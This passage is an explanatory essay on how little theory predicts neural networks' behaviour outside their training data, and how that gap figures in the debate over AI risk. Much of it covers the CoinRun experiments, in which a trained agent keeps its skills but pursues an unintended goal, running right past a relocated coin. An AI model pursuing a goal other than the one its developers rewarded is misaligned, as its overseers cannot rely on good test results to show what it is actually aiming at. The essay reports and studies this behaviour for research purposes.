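# Does ignorance of how neural networks generalise favour sceptics of AI risk or those who warn of it?

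## The dispute and the terms needed to follow it

A neural network is a mathematical function with very many adjustable numbers, called weights, which a computer sets by working through examples in a process called training. Chatbots, image classifiers and many game-playing programs are neural networks. Developers choose the examples and the measure of success, and before they release a network they check that it does well on cases resembling the ones it learned from. It is much harder to predict how the network will behave in other kinds of situations, and nobody has a theory that does so. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) argues that a theory of the training process is emerging, but still calls present understanding "primitive".

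Both sides in the dispute over AI risk use this gap as an argument. Some researchers fear that AI systems far more capable than people will pursue aims nobody intended, with results as bad as human extinction. Those who warn of risk consider such a catastrophe likely enough to require strong precautions. Sceptics consider it unlikely, or think the evidence does not support it. When pressed for proof, sceptics reply that nobody can show that AI will go wrong, and the other side replies that nobody can show that it will go right. Both are right that proof is lacking, because the theory needed to provide it is missing.

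Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares ask, in the online resources for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), why an AI would pursue any end except the one its training rewarded. They answer, "Because there are many ways to perform well in training." An AI that has learned to paint a barn red may have acquired a drive toward bright colours, smooth arm movements or approving looks from its owner, and any of these would get the barn painted. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) respond in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* that millions of people use AI every day in situations that never appeared in its training data, and rarely if ever catch it plotting to kill everyone. They grant that hidden malice is logically possible but find it implausible without specific evidence.

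### Training and the situations outside it

Simon and colleagues list the ingredients of training, all of them open to inspection. The architecture fixes the general form of the function. The data are the examples. An objective, here a loss L, measures how badly the network does on them. Last comes a rule for changing the weights, θ, so as to lower the loss:

θ(t+1) = θ(t) − η∇L(θ(t))

This is gradient descent. The gradient ∇L gives, for each weight, the rate at which the loss would change if that weight moved slightly. Starting from random weights, the rule repeatedly shifts each weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss, and η sets the step size. In reinforcement learning, which is used for tasks where an agent has to act, the agent's own attempts serve as the examples and a numerical reward replaces the correct answer. Updates make the actions that led to reward more likely.

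Every term in the rule concerns performance on the training examples. The training distribution is the range of situations those examples come from, together with how often each situation occurs. Frequency matters because a situation that appears once in a million examples will usually change the weights very little. A situation is off-distribution if it was absent from the training distribution or very rare in it.

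In *AI Safety via Generalization and Caution*, Plaut describes a robot that learns to make coffee on a surface holding only mugs and ingredients. After training, it encounters a surface with a vase on it. The training data are consistent with breaking the vase being good, bad or neutral. Generalisation means how a network behaves on inputs that its training did not include, whether or not anyone wants that behaviour. Inductive bias means whatever makes a training method produce one function rather than others that fit the training data equally well. Inductive bias therefore determines what the robot does to the vase.

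### The CoinRun experiment

One small experiment illustrates all of this, and people on both sides can use it. *Quantifying generalization in reinforcement learning*, a paper from OpenAI, introduced CoinRun, a video game in the style of Sonic. A program generates the levels, so the supply is practically unlimited. The agent has to get past obstacles that kill it on contact to reach a single coin at the end of the level, and only the coin earns a reward.

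In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained agents on 100,000 such levels for 200 million time steps. The coin was always beside the wall at the right-hand end and was worth 10 points. According to Plaut, an agent collects it roughly 95% of the time by the end of such training. The experimenters then moved the coin to a random reachable spot. The agent still got through the level competently, but it generally ignored the coin and carried on to the far end. Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralisation, meaning that the agent keeps its skills off-distribution but uses them for something other than what the reward was for. They contrast it with the more familiar failure in which an agent in a strange situation does nothing sensible.

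Measuring how thoroughly the agent ignored the coin takes some care, because a coin often lies in the path of anything that runs right. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023), in *CoinRun*, repeated the experiment on 50,000 test levels. Their trained agent picked up the coin in 59.13% of them. A crude policy that did nothing except move and jump rightwards at random picked it up in 55.50%. They think the trained agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava plausibly accounts for the difference, and they show it jumping against the right-hand wall with the coin in plain view behind it. (They scored the game differently from the original experimenters, so the two sets of figures do not line up.)

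Langosco and colleagues made the end wall permeable, and the agent went through and kept going right all 114 times it reached the wall. Yet the critic, the part of the network that estimates future reward, gave its highest estimates when the agent was touching the wall but had not yet passed through it. So the critic and the part that chose actions had learned different substitutes for the coin. Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, examined a CoinRun agent's internal state and found signs that it did not represent the coin at all.

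"Get the coin" and "go right" had earned the same reward on every training level, so inductive bias, not the reward, must have favoured one over the other. Langosco and colleagues showed this more clearly in a second game, where they rewarded an agent for reaching a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then offered it a choice between a red line and a yellow gem. Leaving aside runs in which the line blocked the way to the gem, the agent went for the gem 89% of the time in 102 trials. It favoured colour over shape, though the reward had given it no reason to. Langosco and colleagues expect that the goals networks learn in place of the intended one will tend to be simpler or to give more frequent feedback.

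Placing the coin at random in just 2% of CoinRun's training levels made the agent far more likely to go after it wherever it lay, and using a larger share helped further. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, got a similar result by scattering the training coins over the rightmost fifth of the level. Their agent coped with coins anywhere in the level, including places where it had never seen one.

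It is less clear how widely the 2% figure applies. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) point out that nobody had tried smaller shares in CoinRun, and they built three maze games to test such shares. In two of the games, the wrong goal persisted until the two goals differed in about 10% of training levels, while in the third, 1% was enough.

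Abdel Sadek and colleagues explain this with simple arithmetic. Suppose that the return on each level runs from 0 to 1, and that the goals conflict on a fraction α of levels. An agent that pursues the wrong goal perfectly everywhere loses at most α on average. Training never finds the exact optimum, and if it tolerates a shortfall of ε, the wrong-goal agent counts as good enough whenever α is no larger than ε. The theorem shows that training can produce such an agent, but not that it will, because they deliberately left inductive bias out of the model.

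Those who warn of risk draw their lesson from the first half of the story. The reward was correct and the agent did well on new levels of the familiar kind. No number of further tests with the coin at the right-hand end would have exposed the problem, and fixing it required knowing which feature of the levels to vary. Langosco and colleagues themselves conclude that optimising a network for an objective does not guarantee that the network will pursue it, and that a capable system with the wrong goal can do more damage than an incompetent one.

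A sceptic will emphasise the second half. Going right was hardly an alien goal, since the agent had been rewarded for doing so on every level it completed. A little variety in the coin's position during training also removed most of the problem, though there were countless ways it could have failed to. For example, the agent could in principle have learned to seek the coin only in the exact positions used in training, and to run right otherwise. That rule would also have fitted the data, but training produced something much closer to what the designers wanted.

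Both readings are consistent with the experiment. Applying either to a large language model requires a further inference, because the experiment tested a small agent in a game whose relevant variations are easy to list, while nobody can list all the situations a language model might face.

### Three responses to ignorance

Suppose someone had asked, before the coin moved, what the CoinRun agent would do. Without a theory of how networks generalise, one could answer in three ways that matter to the dispute.

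One is the training-like default, the expectation that a network will behave on inputs unlike its training data as it did in training, unless there is specific evidence otherwise. Barnett and colleagues reason this way about chatbots and summarise the idea as "You do get what you train for." In CoinRun, the default predicts that the agent will keep doing what it did in training, but doesn't settle whether that means collecting coins or running right.

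Another is an uninformative prior, a starting assignment of probabilities meant to favour no outcome. The usual way to build one is the principle of indifference, which gives equal probability to outcomes that nothing known separates. It gives even odds to two candidate goals, the coin and the right-hand wall, but if only one of a thousand candidates is acceptable, it gives that one a chance of one in a thousand. A counting argument is an inference of this sort, from the number of possible networks with some property to the probability that training will produce one. It is one way to get from the barn painter's many possible drives to the conclusion in Yudkowsky and Soares's book, quoted by Barnett and colleagues, that the preferences of a mature AI are "vanishingly unlikely to be aligned with our own".

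The presumption of risk is the rule that people should treat a system as dangerous until evidence shows it is safe enough. *AI Risk Skepticism* (2021) states, with few qualifications, that AI developers must establish that their technology is safe, at deployment and throughout its working life, and that safety researchers do not have to show that it is dangerous. Applied to CoinRun, the rule keeps the agent out of use until somebody has tested it with the coin elsewhere, but it does not predict what the agent will do.

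The training-like default and the uninformative prior are about what to believe, and they compete directly because they can assign very different probabilities to the same event. The presumption of risk is mainly about what to do, so a person can combine it with almost any belief. Someone who thinks a network will probably behave well may still want it tested first. The presumption also doesn't require an exact probability. In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, a brief from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, Lohn (2026) observes that there is little empirical evidence about catastrophic AI risk and recommends that policymakers use tools besides probabilities to handle uncertainty.

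### Two burdens of proof

The phrase "burden of proof" covers two duties, and confusing them makes the dispute hard to follow. The burden of proof for a claim is the duty of whoever asserts it to give evidence. "This network will pursue harmful ends once it is more capable" and "this network will stay as friendly as it is now" are both assertions, and failing to prove one does nothing to establish the other. Someone who asserts neither has no such burden, and can suspend judgement for as long as the evidence is missing.

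The burden of proof for a decision is the duty to give evidence, and it falls on whoever wants to act, or to stop others from acting, before the question is settled. Nobody can put off decisions about AI indefinitely. A company with a finished model either releases it this month or does not, and a legislature that waits for better science leaves the existing rules in force. People who agree about every probability can therefore still disagree about who should have to give evidence first.

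*AI Risk Skepticism* places the duty on developers because they introduce the hazard, but Narayanan and Kapoor, in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, place it on governments that want to restrict developers. They hold that a liberal state should not limit people's freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject, and that the need for justification grows when a policy imposes heavy burdens that fall unevenly. Their example is a restriction on AI models that companies release for anyone to download.

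Without a theory of how neural networks generalise, this burden of proof is hard to meet, whoever bears it. In *Can you say more about what part of this relates to a ban on AI development?*, an online exchange about placing the burden on developers, one participant objects that demanding proof of safety makes sense only where people already know that some kinds of model are safe. Nobody knows that, so the demand, enforced as written, would amount to a complete ban on AI development. If governments instead had to prove that a model would behave dangerously in situations unlike its training before they could restrict it, they could hardly ever act in time.

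## Establishing what current theory can and cannot predict

The premise that both sides share, that we don't know how neural networks generalise, is too strong if taken literally. Mathematicians have been proving theorems about learning from examples since the late 1960s, and some of these give useful guarantees even for very large networks. But nearly all the theorems concern new cases that resemble the training examples. For cases that don't, there are only a few theorems about simplified networks and some experimental regularities, none of which predicts what a capable AI would aim at.

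### Guarantees for familiar situations

Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026), in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*, explain the classical theory using a shopper who has tasted some mangoes and wants to tell good ones from bad by colour and softness, each on a scale from 0 to 1. A classifier is any rule that marks part of the square of possible colours and softnesses as "good". Its training error is the share of tasted mangoes it gets wrong, and its true error is the probability that it will get the next mango wrong. The shopper wants a low true error but can compute only the training error.

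A generalisation bound is a theorem that limits the gap between these two errors. The classical kind covers a whole class H of classifiers at once, such as all those that divide the square with a straight line. If the sample is large enough, then with probability at least 1 − δ,

|training error of h − true error of h| ≤ ε, for every h in H

The δ allows for the chance that the shopper happened to buy unrepresentative mangoes. Because the inequality holds for every classifier in the class, it holds for whichever one training selects. The number of examples needed depends on the capacity of the class, which is roughly how flexibly it can fit arbitrary labels. One standard measure of capacity, the VC dimension, is the size of the largest set of points that the class can label in every possible way. Straight lines have a low VC dimension, but the class of all polynomial curves has an infinite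 one, so no number of mangoes is enough for that class.

All of this assumes that the tasted mangoes and the future ones are independent draws from the same distribution. If the shopper moves to a city that sells other varieties, the theorem no longer applies. Sterkenburg and colleagues call the assumption crucial to the theory and note that it is a substantial claim about the uniformity of nature, though the puzzle that interests them does not depend on it. The dispute over AI risk depends almost entirely on whether the assumption holds.

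Even where the assumption holds, the guarantee is weak for rare situations, because it limits only the average error. Suppose a network's true error is at most ε, and one kind of situation makes up a fraction p of the distribution. That situation contributes p times its own error rate to the total, so the error rate in that situation can be at most ε/p. With ε = 0.02 and p = 0.1, the limit is 20%. With p = 0.001, it is 2,000%, so the network could fail every time that situation came up and still satisfy the guarantee.

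CoinRun shows the other limitation. A generalisation bound would have certified an agent that sought the coin and an agent that ran right alike.

### Networks that memorised noise

Theorists used to explain the success of neural networks either by the limited capacity of the class they belonged to or by regularisation, meaning any technique that steers training away from complicated solutions. Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) undermined both explanations with one test in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*. They replaced every label in CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories, with a random one, so that a frog might be labelled "truck" and the labels no longer had any relation to the images. They then trained standard networks on these labels without changing the settings.

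A small version of the Inception network, with about 1.65 million weights, matched 100% of the random labels in training. On new images it scored 9.78%, about what guessing would achieve. With the true labels, the same network also reached 100% in training but got 85.75% of new images right. Fitting the random labels did not take much longer than fitting the true ones. On ImageNet, a far larger collection with 1,000 categories, another Inception network matched 95.20% of about a million random labels. Networks could also fit labels to images made of random pixels.

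The architecture, training method and number of examples were the same with true and random labels. An explanation based only on these factors must predict the same gap between training and test accuracy in both cases, but the gap was about 14 percentage points with true labels and 90 with random ones. VC dimension and Rademacher complexity both depend only on the class of functions. Rademacher complexity measures how well the class can fit random labels, so it takes roughly its worst possible value here. The bounds built on these measures are still true, but they permit any error rate.

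Uniform stability, another candidate explanation, measures how much replacing a single example can change the result of training, and it does not depend on the labels either. The usual regularisation techniques helped Inception, which scored 89.05% on new images with them switched on, but it kept most of that accuracy without them.

Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, replies that theorists had been looking at the wrong bounds. Others, known for decades, depend on the particular function that training finds and not on the size of the whole class. In one of them, with probability at least 1 − δ,

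true error ≤ training error + √[(K ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / 2n]

Here n is the number of independent training examples, and K is the length in bits of the shortest program that reproduces the trained network's function, given its architecture. Nobody can compute K exactly, but the size of any compressed file that stores the network is an upper limit on K, after a small correction.

The random labels don't undermine this bound, because it can be informative when a network has found a pattern but not when it has memorised noise. With 50,000 examples and δ = 0.05, if a network compresses to 1,400 bits, the square root is about 0.10, so the true error is at most ten percentage points above the training error. Stored in full, at 32 bits for each of 1.65 million weights, the network takes up about 53 million bits and the square root is about 19, which is useless because an error rate cannot exceed 1.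 The bound is therefore useful only if the network can be compressed enough, and random labels limit how far it can be. Fifty thousand arbitrary choices among ten categories carry about 166,000 bits of information. Any network that reproduces them all must contain at least about that much, which makes the square root greater than 1.

Real networks compress well enough for this to matter. Wilson cites a bound that, with at least 95% probability, limits the error of a CIFAR-10 network with millions of weights to 16.6%. Other kinds of model can behave the same way. Wilson fits a polynomial of order 150 with a penalty that rises with the power of each term. It fits every point of pure noise, yet also gives a sensible curve for orderly data.

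Sterkenburg and colleagues object that this leaves part of the success unexplained. The compression bound is tight only if the functions that fit the data are compressible, which depends on the data and is not established by the theorem. The length of a description also depends on the language used to write it. Wilson supports the assumption of compressibility with evidence that networks are biased towards compressible patterns and that such patterns are common in natural data, but does not claim that deep learning is fully understood.

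Both positions seem right about different things. The bound is valid whether or not anyone can explain why real data are compressible, and it distinguishes cases that the older measures could not. But someone has to train the network and compress it before the bound yields a number, so it can limit the error of a trained network but can't predict that error before training. *Do we know why deep learning generalizes yet?*, a blog post from about 2022, says flatly that no one can accurately predict a network's performance on new data from the same distribution. It also describes tests in which networks rated as more complex by many proposed measures had smaller generalisation gaps, the opposite of what those measures should show. The compression bounds make the post's answer look too pessimistic, though an upper limit on error is still less informative than an accurate prediction.

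It matters more for the dispute over AI risk that all these bounds concern average performance on data drawn from the same source as the training data. A sceptic can fairly say that good behaviour in familiar situations is neither luck nor a complete mystery, but would need a different theorem to say the same about unfamiliar ones.

### From one distribution to another

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, supply one. They ask when a classifier trained on one distribution, the source, will work on another, the target. One of their examples is a spam filter trained on the email of existing users and then given to a new user, whose email is different. For classifiers that answer yes or no, they prove that

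target error ≤ source error + ½d + λ

The source error is the filter's error rate on email like that of the existing users. λ is the sum of the source and target error rates of the best joint predictor, the classifier in the class for which that sum is smallest. The divergence d measures how far apart the source and target distributions are, based on how often classifiers in the class disagree with each other on each. Half of d is the largest difference, for any pair of classifiers in the class, between their rate of disagreement on source email and their rate on target email.

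The proof starts from the fact that the trained filter can be wrong on the target only where the best joint predictor is wrong or where the two disagree. By the definition of d, their disagreement rate on the target is at most their disagreement rate on the source plus ½d. On the source, they can disagree only where one of them is wrong, so that rate is at most the sum of their source errors. The filter's target error is therefore at most its source error plus ½d plus λ, where λ is the sum of the best joint predictor's errors on the two distributions.

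Suppose the filter gets 2% of source email wrong. A tenth of the new user's email is of a kind that existing users never received, and this makes ½d equal to 0.10. The best joint predictor gets 1% wrong on the source and 2% on the target, so λ is 0.03. Then

0.02 + 0.10 + 0.03 = 0.15

and the filter will misclassify at most 15% of the new user's email. That is a much weaker guarantee than 2%, but still a real one.

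Suppose the distributions do not overlap, perhaps because the new user writes only in a language absent from the training data. A flexible enough class contains two classifiers that agree on every source message and disagree on every target message, much like "get the coin" and "go right". Their rate of disagreement rises from 0 on the source to 1 on the target, so ½d equals 1. With the other numbers unchanged, the bound on the target error is 1.05, which even a classifier that is always wrong satisfies. Networks that can fit random labels are likely to be this flexible.

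The bound is hard to apply even for modest changes. One can estimate d without correct labels by training a classifier to tell source messages from target messages, though this takes more data as the capacity of the class grows. Estimating λ does require correct labels from the target, and Ben-David and colleagues instead assume that some classifier does well on both distributions. Nobody has a sample of the situations that a future AI system will encounter for the first time, so neither quantity can be estimated for the cases that worry people most.

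Even with a limit of 1.05, the filter might handle the new language perfectly. Someone who warns of risk can use the theorem to show that good test results guarantee nothing about sufficiently different situations, but not to work out how likely bad behaviour is. A sceptic who expects good behaviour to continue needs a reason from outside the theorem.

### What the no-free-lunch theorem leaves open

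The no-free-lunch theorems can look like proof that nobody will ever do better. Suppose a network has learned the labels of some inputs and three more inputs remain, each with a true label of yes or no. There are eight possible combinations of true labels. If all eight are equally likely, any set of predictions will get one and a half labels right on average. Wilson states the general result that every model is equally good in expectation over all datasets drawn uniformly. Sterkenburg and colleagues cite a related version, in which every learning algorithm has some distribution on which it will probably do badly.

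The no-free-lunch theorem implies that no learning method can succeed without an inductive bias, and that a bias which helps with some data will hurt with other data. Real networks may still do better than guesswork on new inputs, because the theorem gives equal weight to every conceivable dataset, and most of those are noise. The theorem derives the consequences of this uninformative prior but gives no reason to adopt it.

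Real data are far from uniform. Simon and colleagues point out that many kinds of images and sounds share statistical regularities, and that word frequencies follow the same type of law in many languages. This helps explain how one architecture, the transformer, can work well on text, images and much else.

The theorem also concerns whether a network's predictions are true, which is separate from whether anyone can foresee them. The network's outputs on unfamiliar inputs might follow a simple rule and still be wrong.

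### Two regularities outside the training data

Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, proved that some networks do follow a simple rule. They studied networks made of ReLU units, which pass on positive numbers and turn negative ones into zero. Start at the origin of the space of inputs and travel outwards in a fixed direction v. Far enough along, the network's output f changes at a constant rate:

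f(x + hv) − f(x) → βh, as x moves further out along v

The slope β depends on the direction and the training data. In experiments, the outputs became linear almost immediately outside the range of the training data, and a straight line accounted for more than 99% of their variation there. A network trained on part of a parabola will therefore fit the curve within that part and predict a straight line beyond it. This is why these networks failed to extrapolate quadratic, cosine and square-root functions.

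When the true function is linear, such a network can learn it everywhere if the training examples cover every direction. In tests where the examples covered only some directions, the errors outside those directions were much larger. Xu and colleagues compare this to a set of photographs in which camels appear only in deserts, so some combinations of features are missing. The CoinRun training levels had a similar gap.

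The proofs assume a two-layer network of infinite width, trained in infinitely small steps. Experiments showed the same straightening in ordinary networks of various depths and widths, but networks made of other units extrapolate differently.

Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, found that as inputs become less like the training data, the outputs of image and text networks tend to drift towards a constant. They altered the inputs by, for instance, adding noise, rotating digits or replacing photographs with sketches. The constant is the answer that would minimise the training loss if the network had to give the same answer to every input. For an image classifier, that means giving each category a probability equal to its frequency in the training data. The drift appeared on eight datasets, with three kinds of loss, and in both transformers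 and convolutional networks, an older design for images. Unfamiliar inputs seem to produce weaker signals in the later layers, so the network's constant terms determine the output.

Designers can exploit this. Kang and colleagues trained networks to predict a reward of 1 for naming the right category, −4 for naming a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. With ten equally common categories, a blind guess is worth 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × (−4) = −3.5 on average, so abstaining is the best blind choice. A network that drifts towards this constant answer becomes more cautious as its inputs get stranger. The method worked well in their tests.

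The pattern has exceptions, including adversarial inputs, which someone has altered to fool the network. Kang and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot yet say exactly when the drift will occur or how far it will go.

Xu and colleagues pushed inputs outwards along a line and found outputs that climbed in a straight line without limit. Kang and colleagues mostly distorted images or changed their style, and found outputs that tended towards a constant. These findings are compatible because the two studies changed the inputs in different ways, but someone who knew only that an input was off-distribution could not say which pattern to expect.

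Sceptics might take some comfort from the drift towards a constant, since a system that falls back on a default output when inputs are unfamiliar is unlikely to carry out a harmful plan. CoinRun is a reason not to rely on that, because the agent stayed competent in a situation that was new in one important respect and familiar in nearly all others. Fears about advanced AI mostly concern cases like that, which neither result covers.

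### A mechanics of learning

In the most hopeful survey of the field, Simon and colleagues expect a "mechanics" of learning comparable to the mechanics of physics. They offer five lines of evidence. One is that theorists can solve some simplified networks exactly, and have found that linear networks learn the strongest patterns in the data first. Another is that theorists can study infinitely large networks, which either keep their internal features almost fixed or develop new ones, depending on how the designer scales the starting weights.

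The best-known evidence is a set of empirical laws under which, within a family of architectures, loss on test data falls predictably, following a power law, as developers add computing power, data or weights. Engineers can also tune the step size on a small network and use it on a much wider one. Very different networks often arrive at similar results. For example, image generators with different architectures produce nearly identical pictures when they start from the same random noise.

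That last finding is the most directly relevant to the dispute. If different architectures generalise in the same way where the data don't settle the answer, their inductive biases must have a lot in common, and a theory of those biases might cover many systems. Simon and colleagues caution that nobody knows how far this convergence extends. When researchers compare the internal workings of networks, the amount of convergence they find also depends on the measure of similarity they choose.

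Most of this work describes aggregates, and is modelled on the kind of physics that predicts the pressure of a gas without following each molecule. Test loss, the quantity that the power laws describe, is an average over many examples. It could stay exactly on the predicted curve while a network behaved terribly in one situation in a million, as the ε/p calculation shows. The power laws also come from measurement more than deduction, because nobody can yet work out from first principles how steep the curve will be across realistic settings. Simon and colleagues, who call present understanding primitive, add that engineers still find their training methods largely by trial and error, and that theory has little role in daily practice.

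Simon and colleagues also distinguish three levels at which one can study a network, which they call physics, biology and psychology. Their mechanics is the physics. The biology is mechanistic interpretability, which looks for the working parts inside a trained network. The psychology covers a model's capabilities, personality and goals, and they place it farthest from the physics. Claims that an AI will seek power or stay friendly are psychological, so the physics could advance a long way without settling them. They do hope, however, that the physics will give interpretability a firmer basis and thereby help safety research.

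They list ten open problems on which they expect major progress within a decade. None of them is about what a trained network will do off-distribution. The closest is whether training implicitly minimises some measure of complexity and, if so, which one. Someone who knew the measure could in principle have compared the complexity of "go right" and "get the coin" before the experiment and predicted which one the agent would learn. Two other problems on the list, how to describe the structure of natural data and how to define the features that networks learn, would probably have to be solved before anyone could make such a prediction for a language model.

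| Question | Can theory answer it? | Basis and limits |
|---|---|---|
| How often will a finished network go wrong on new cases from its training distribution? | Yes, as an upper limit on the average | Compression bounds; no protection in rare situations |
| What will a very wide two-layer ReLU network output far from its training data? | Yes | Straight-line theorem of Xu and colleagues; idealised training |
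| Why do networks that can memorise noise do well on real data? | Partly | Wilson cites compressibility; Sterkenburg and colleagues want a reason why it helps |
| How much will more data or computing power reduce the average loss? | Partly | Measured power laws; nobody can derive the curves in general |
| How much worse will a classifier do on a somewhat different distribution? | Partly | Bound of Ben-David and colleagues; requires a good joint predictor and enough overlap |
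| Will a classifier become more cautious on strange inputs? | Partly | Tendency that Kang and colleagues observed; known exceptions |
| Which of several goals that earned the same reward will an agent pursue? | No | Depends on inductive biases that nobody can yet specify |
| What will a capable language model do in a situation unlike any in its training? | No | Not among the open problems that Simon and colleagues list |

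## Expecting a network to behave as it did in training

People predict what colleagues, dogs and cars will do without a theory of how any of them work. They assume that past behaviour will continue, and they are usually right. Sceptics can use the same reasoning to defend the expectation that a neural network will behave as it did in training, without waiting for a better theory of how networks generalise.

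### The argument from everyday use

Barnett and colleagues imagine a co-worker who brings homemade cookies to the office, perhaps out of kindness or perhaps as a plot to poison everyone. The plot is implausible without specific evidence that the co-worker wants people dead, even though many goals could lead a person to share food and one could say that most of them are not generous.

The story is a reply to a passage in which Yudkowsky and Soares discount the friendliness of today's chatbots. They argue that training repeatedly rewarded these systems for sounding friendly, so friendly talk reveals little about what is going on inside them. They also argue that most of the goals that could produce such talk would end badly if a powerful AI pursued them. Barnett and colleagues reply that one could dismiss anybody's good behaviour this way. They add that their point about everyday use still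 holds when developers give chatbots new powers, such as access to new tools. To them, failures such as flattery and antisemitic outbursts seem rare and recognisably human.

People eat the co-worker's cookies partly because they know this colleague, but also because they know a great deal about human beings in general, including how rarely they poison their colleagues. Nobody knows as much about highly capable AI systems. A sceptic can say that language models will resemble people because they learn from human writing, but that further premise needs its own evidence.

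Barnett and colleagues also think the default should hold because training has more in common with human learning than with natural selection. Yudkowsky and Soares compare training to natural selection, whose results, such as the human taste for ice cream, would have been hard to predict. Barnett and colleagues object that natural selection works only on the genome, which contains little information compared with a brain and nothing that an animal learns during its life, whereas gradient descent adjusts every weight in a network directly. The results of human learning can be easier to predict. For example, someone who grows up where everybody condemns lending money at interest will very probably condemn it too.

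This helps to explain why training works so well on the behaviour it covers, but it is less help with other behaviour. The CoinRun agent's training had the same fine control over every weight, and the agent still ran past the coin. Similarly, it is easy to predict what the person from the strict culture will think of an ordinary loan, but harder to predict what they will think of a farmer who sells a field to a merchant and promises to buy it back next year for more.

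Some people who fear a catastrophe also give weight to the argument from experience. In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, a November 2025 essay on Yudkowsky and Soares's book, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith thinks it plausible that advanced AI systems will have strange motives. But he takes some comfort from how well current systems behave in situations at least somewhat outside their training. He complains that worried people often use the evidence selectively, treating a chatbot's outburst as a sign that making AI safe is hard but not treating the rarity of outbursts as a sign that it is easy.

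Probability theory supports the complaint, though the effect can be small. Suppose someone thinks a type of AI has a 20% chance of being dangerous and a 10% chance of behaving badly in the next new situation, and would raise the danger estimate to 40% if it did. The two possible later estimates, weighted by their probabilities, must average 20%, so good behaviour must lower the estimate to (0.20 − 0.10 × 0.40)/0.90, or just under 18%.

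Carlsmith also compares a safe AI to an image classifier that recognises cats. The classifier can work well on unfamiliar photographs even though it processes them differently from humans and makes mistakes on doctored images that would not fool a person. If a network could not generalise well merely because many functions fit its training data, this classifier should fail too. There is a good deal of experimental evidence about such classifiers, though Carlsmith claims no expertise in it.

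### Accuracy under changed conditions

For *Accuracy on the Line* (2021), Miller, Taori and colleagues trained more than 3,000 models, including neural networks and older kinds of classifier. They measured each model's accuracy on new examples from its training distribution and on examples from a different distribution, then plotted one against the other on scales stretched near 0% and 100%.

When models' accuracy on new data was plotted against their accuracy on data like that used in training, the models often fell almost exactly on a straight line. For 1,060 models trained on CIFAR-10 and tested on a newly collected set of similar pictures, the line accounted for 99.7% of the variation in accuracy on the new set. The figure was 98.4% for satellite images from later years. It was lower for photographs from wildlife cameras in new places, at 88% for models first trained on a large general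 collection of images and 54% for models that were not. In tests on CIFAR-10, changing the amount of data or the length of training moved models only along the line.

Accuracy usually dropped in the new conditions, but models that did better on familiar images generally did better on unfamiliar ones too. The bound of Ben-David and colleagues limits how large the drop can be, but does not predict this pattern. For a sceptic, the pattern is good evidence that ordinary progress on familiar cases carries over to others.

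Miller and colleagues also found exceptions. In one task, models had to detect tumours in tissue slides from a hospital that had supplied no training data and that stained and photographed its slides differently. Among models that were right 95% of the time on slides from the familiar hospitals, accuracy on the new hospital's slides ranged from about 50%, no better than chance, to 95%.

Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022), in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, examined the same slides more closely. They retrained the last layer of ten networks for one to ten passes through the data. As accuracy at the familiar hospitals rose, accuracy at the new one tended to fall. The pattern disappeared when they pooled the networks and plotted only the versions with ten passes, which suggests how earlier studies could have missed it. They also found inverse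 relationships, to varying extents, in four of five other datasets.

Such reversals can happen when a feature predicts the right answer in training but not elsewhere. Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* gives the example of a network trained on images where cows mostly appear on grass, which then labels any animal on grass a cow. Relying more on the grass may improve the network's accuracy on similar photographs while making it more likely to mislabel a camel in a meadow.

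Averages can conceal this problem. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, studied 1,800 models that classified chest X-rays. Models that were more accurate on familiar X-rays also tended to be more accurate on images from a new hospital system (a correlation of +0.86). On a subset containing 77% of the new images, however, they tended to be less accurate (−0.60). The researchers had searched for such a subset, which makes finding one less surprising. But they checked the result on models they had not used in the search, and randomly chosen subsets kept the strong positive correlation. Some datasets had no large subset of this kind. In one collection of sketches, the largest clear example contained only 6% of the images.

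Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) conclude in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* that most standard tests don't change the data in ways that would expose a network's reliance on misleading features. The straight-line relationship between networks' accuracy on data like their training data and their accuracy on changed data may therefore partly reflect which changes researchers chose to test.

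Even the best of these lines gives limited support for expecting a network to behave as it did in training. Researchers can draw it only after testing many models in the new conditions, so they cannot use it to learn in advance how those conditions will affect accuracy. It also measures skill at a task the researchers have specified, whereas the CoinRun agent failed in a different way, by staying skilful while pursuing the wrong goal.

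### What "the same" means

No amount of good test results would remove the ambiguity CoinRun exposed about which description of the training behaviour to carry forward. The philosopher Nelson Goodman posed the classic version of this problem in 1955 and called it the new riddle of induction. *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011) illustrates it with the hypothesis that all emeralds are green and the rival hypothesis that all emeralds are green before January 1, 2030 and blue afterwards. Every emerald examined so far fits both.

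The second hypothesis looks contrived because it mentions a date. Goodman replied that this depends on the language one speaks. Let "grue" mean green before 2030 and blue afterwards, and let "bleen" mean blue before 2030 and green afterwards. Someone who grew up with these words can state the second hypothesis as "all emeralds are grue", but has to state the first as "all emeralds are grue before 2030 and bleen afterwards", so the familiar hypothesis now needs a date. As *A not-too-simple solution to Goodman's New Riddle of induction* (2025) explains, Goodman accepted that nothing guarantees that past regularities will continue. He asked why people treat one statement as a legitimate conjecture and reject another that the data support equally well.

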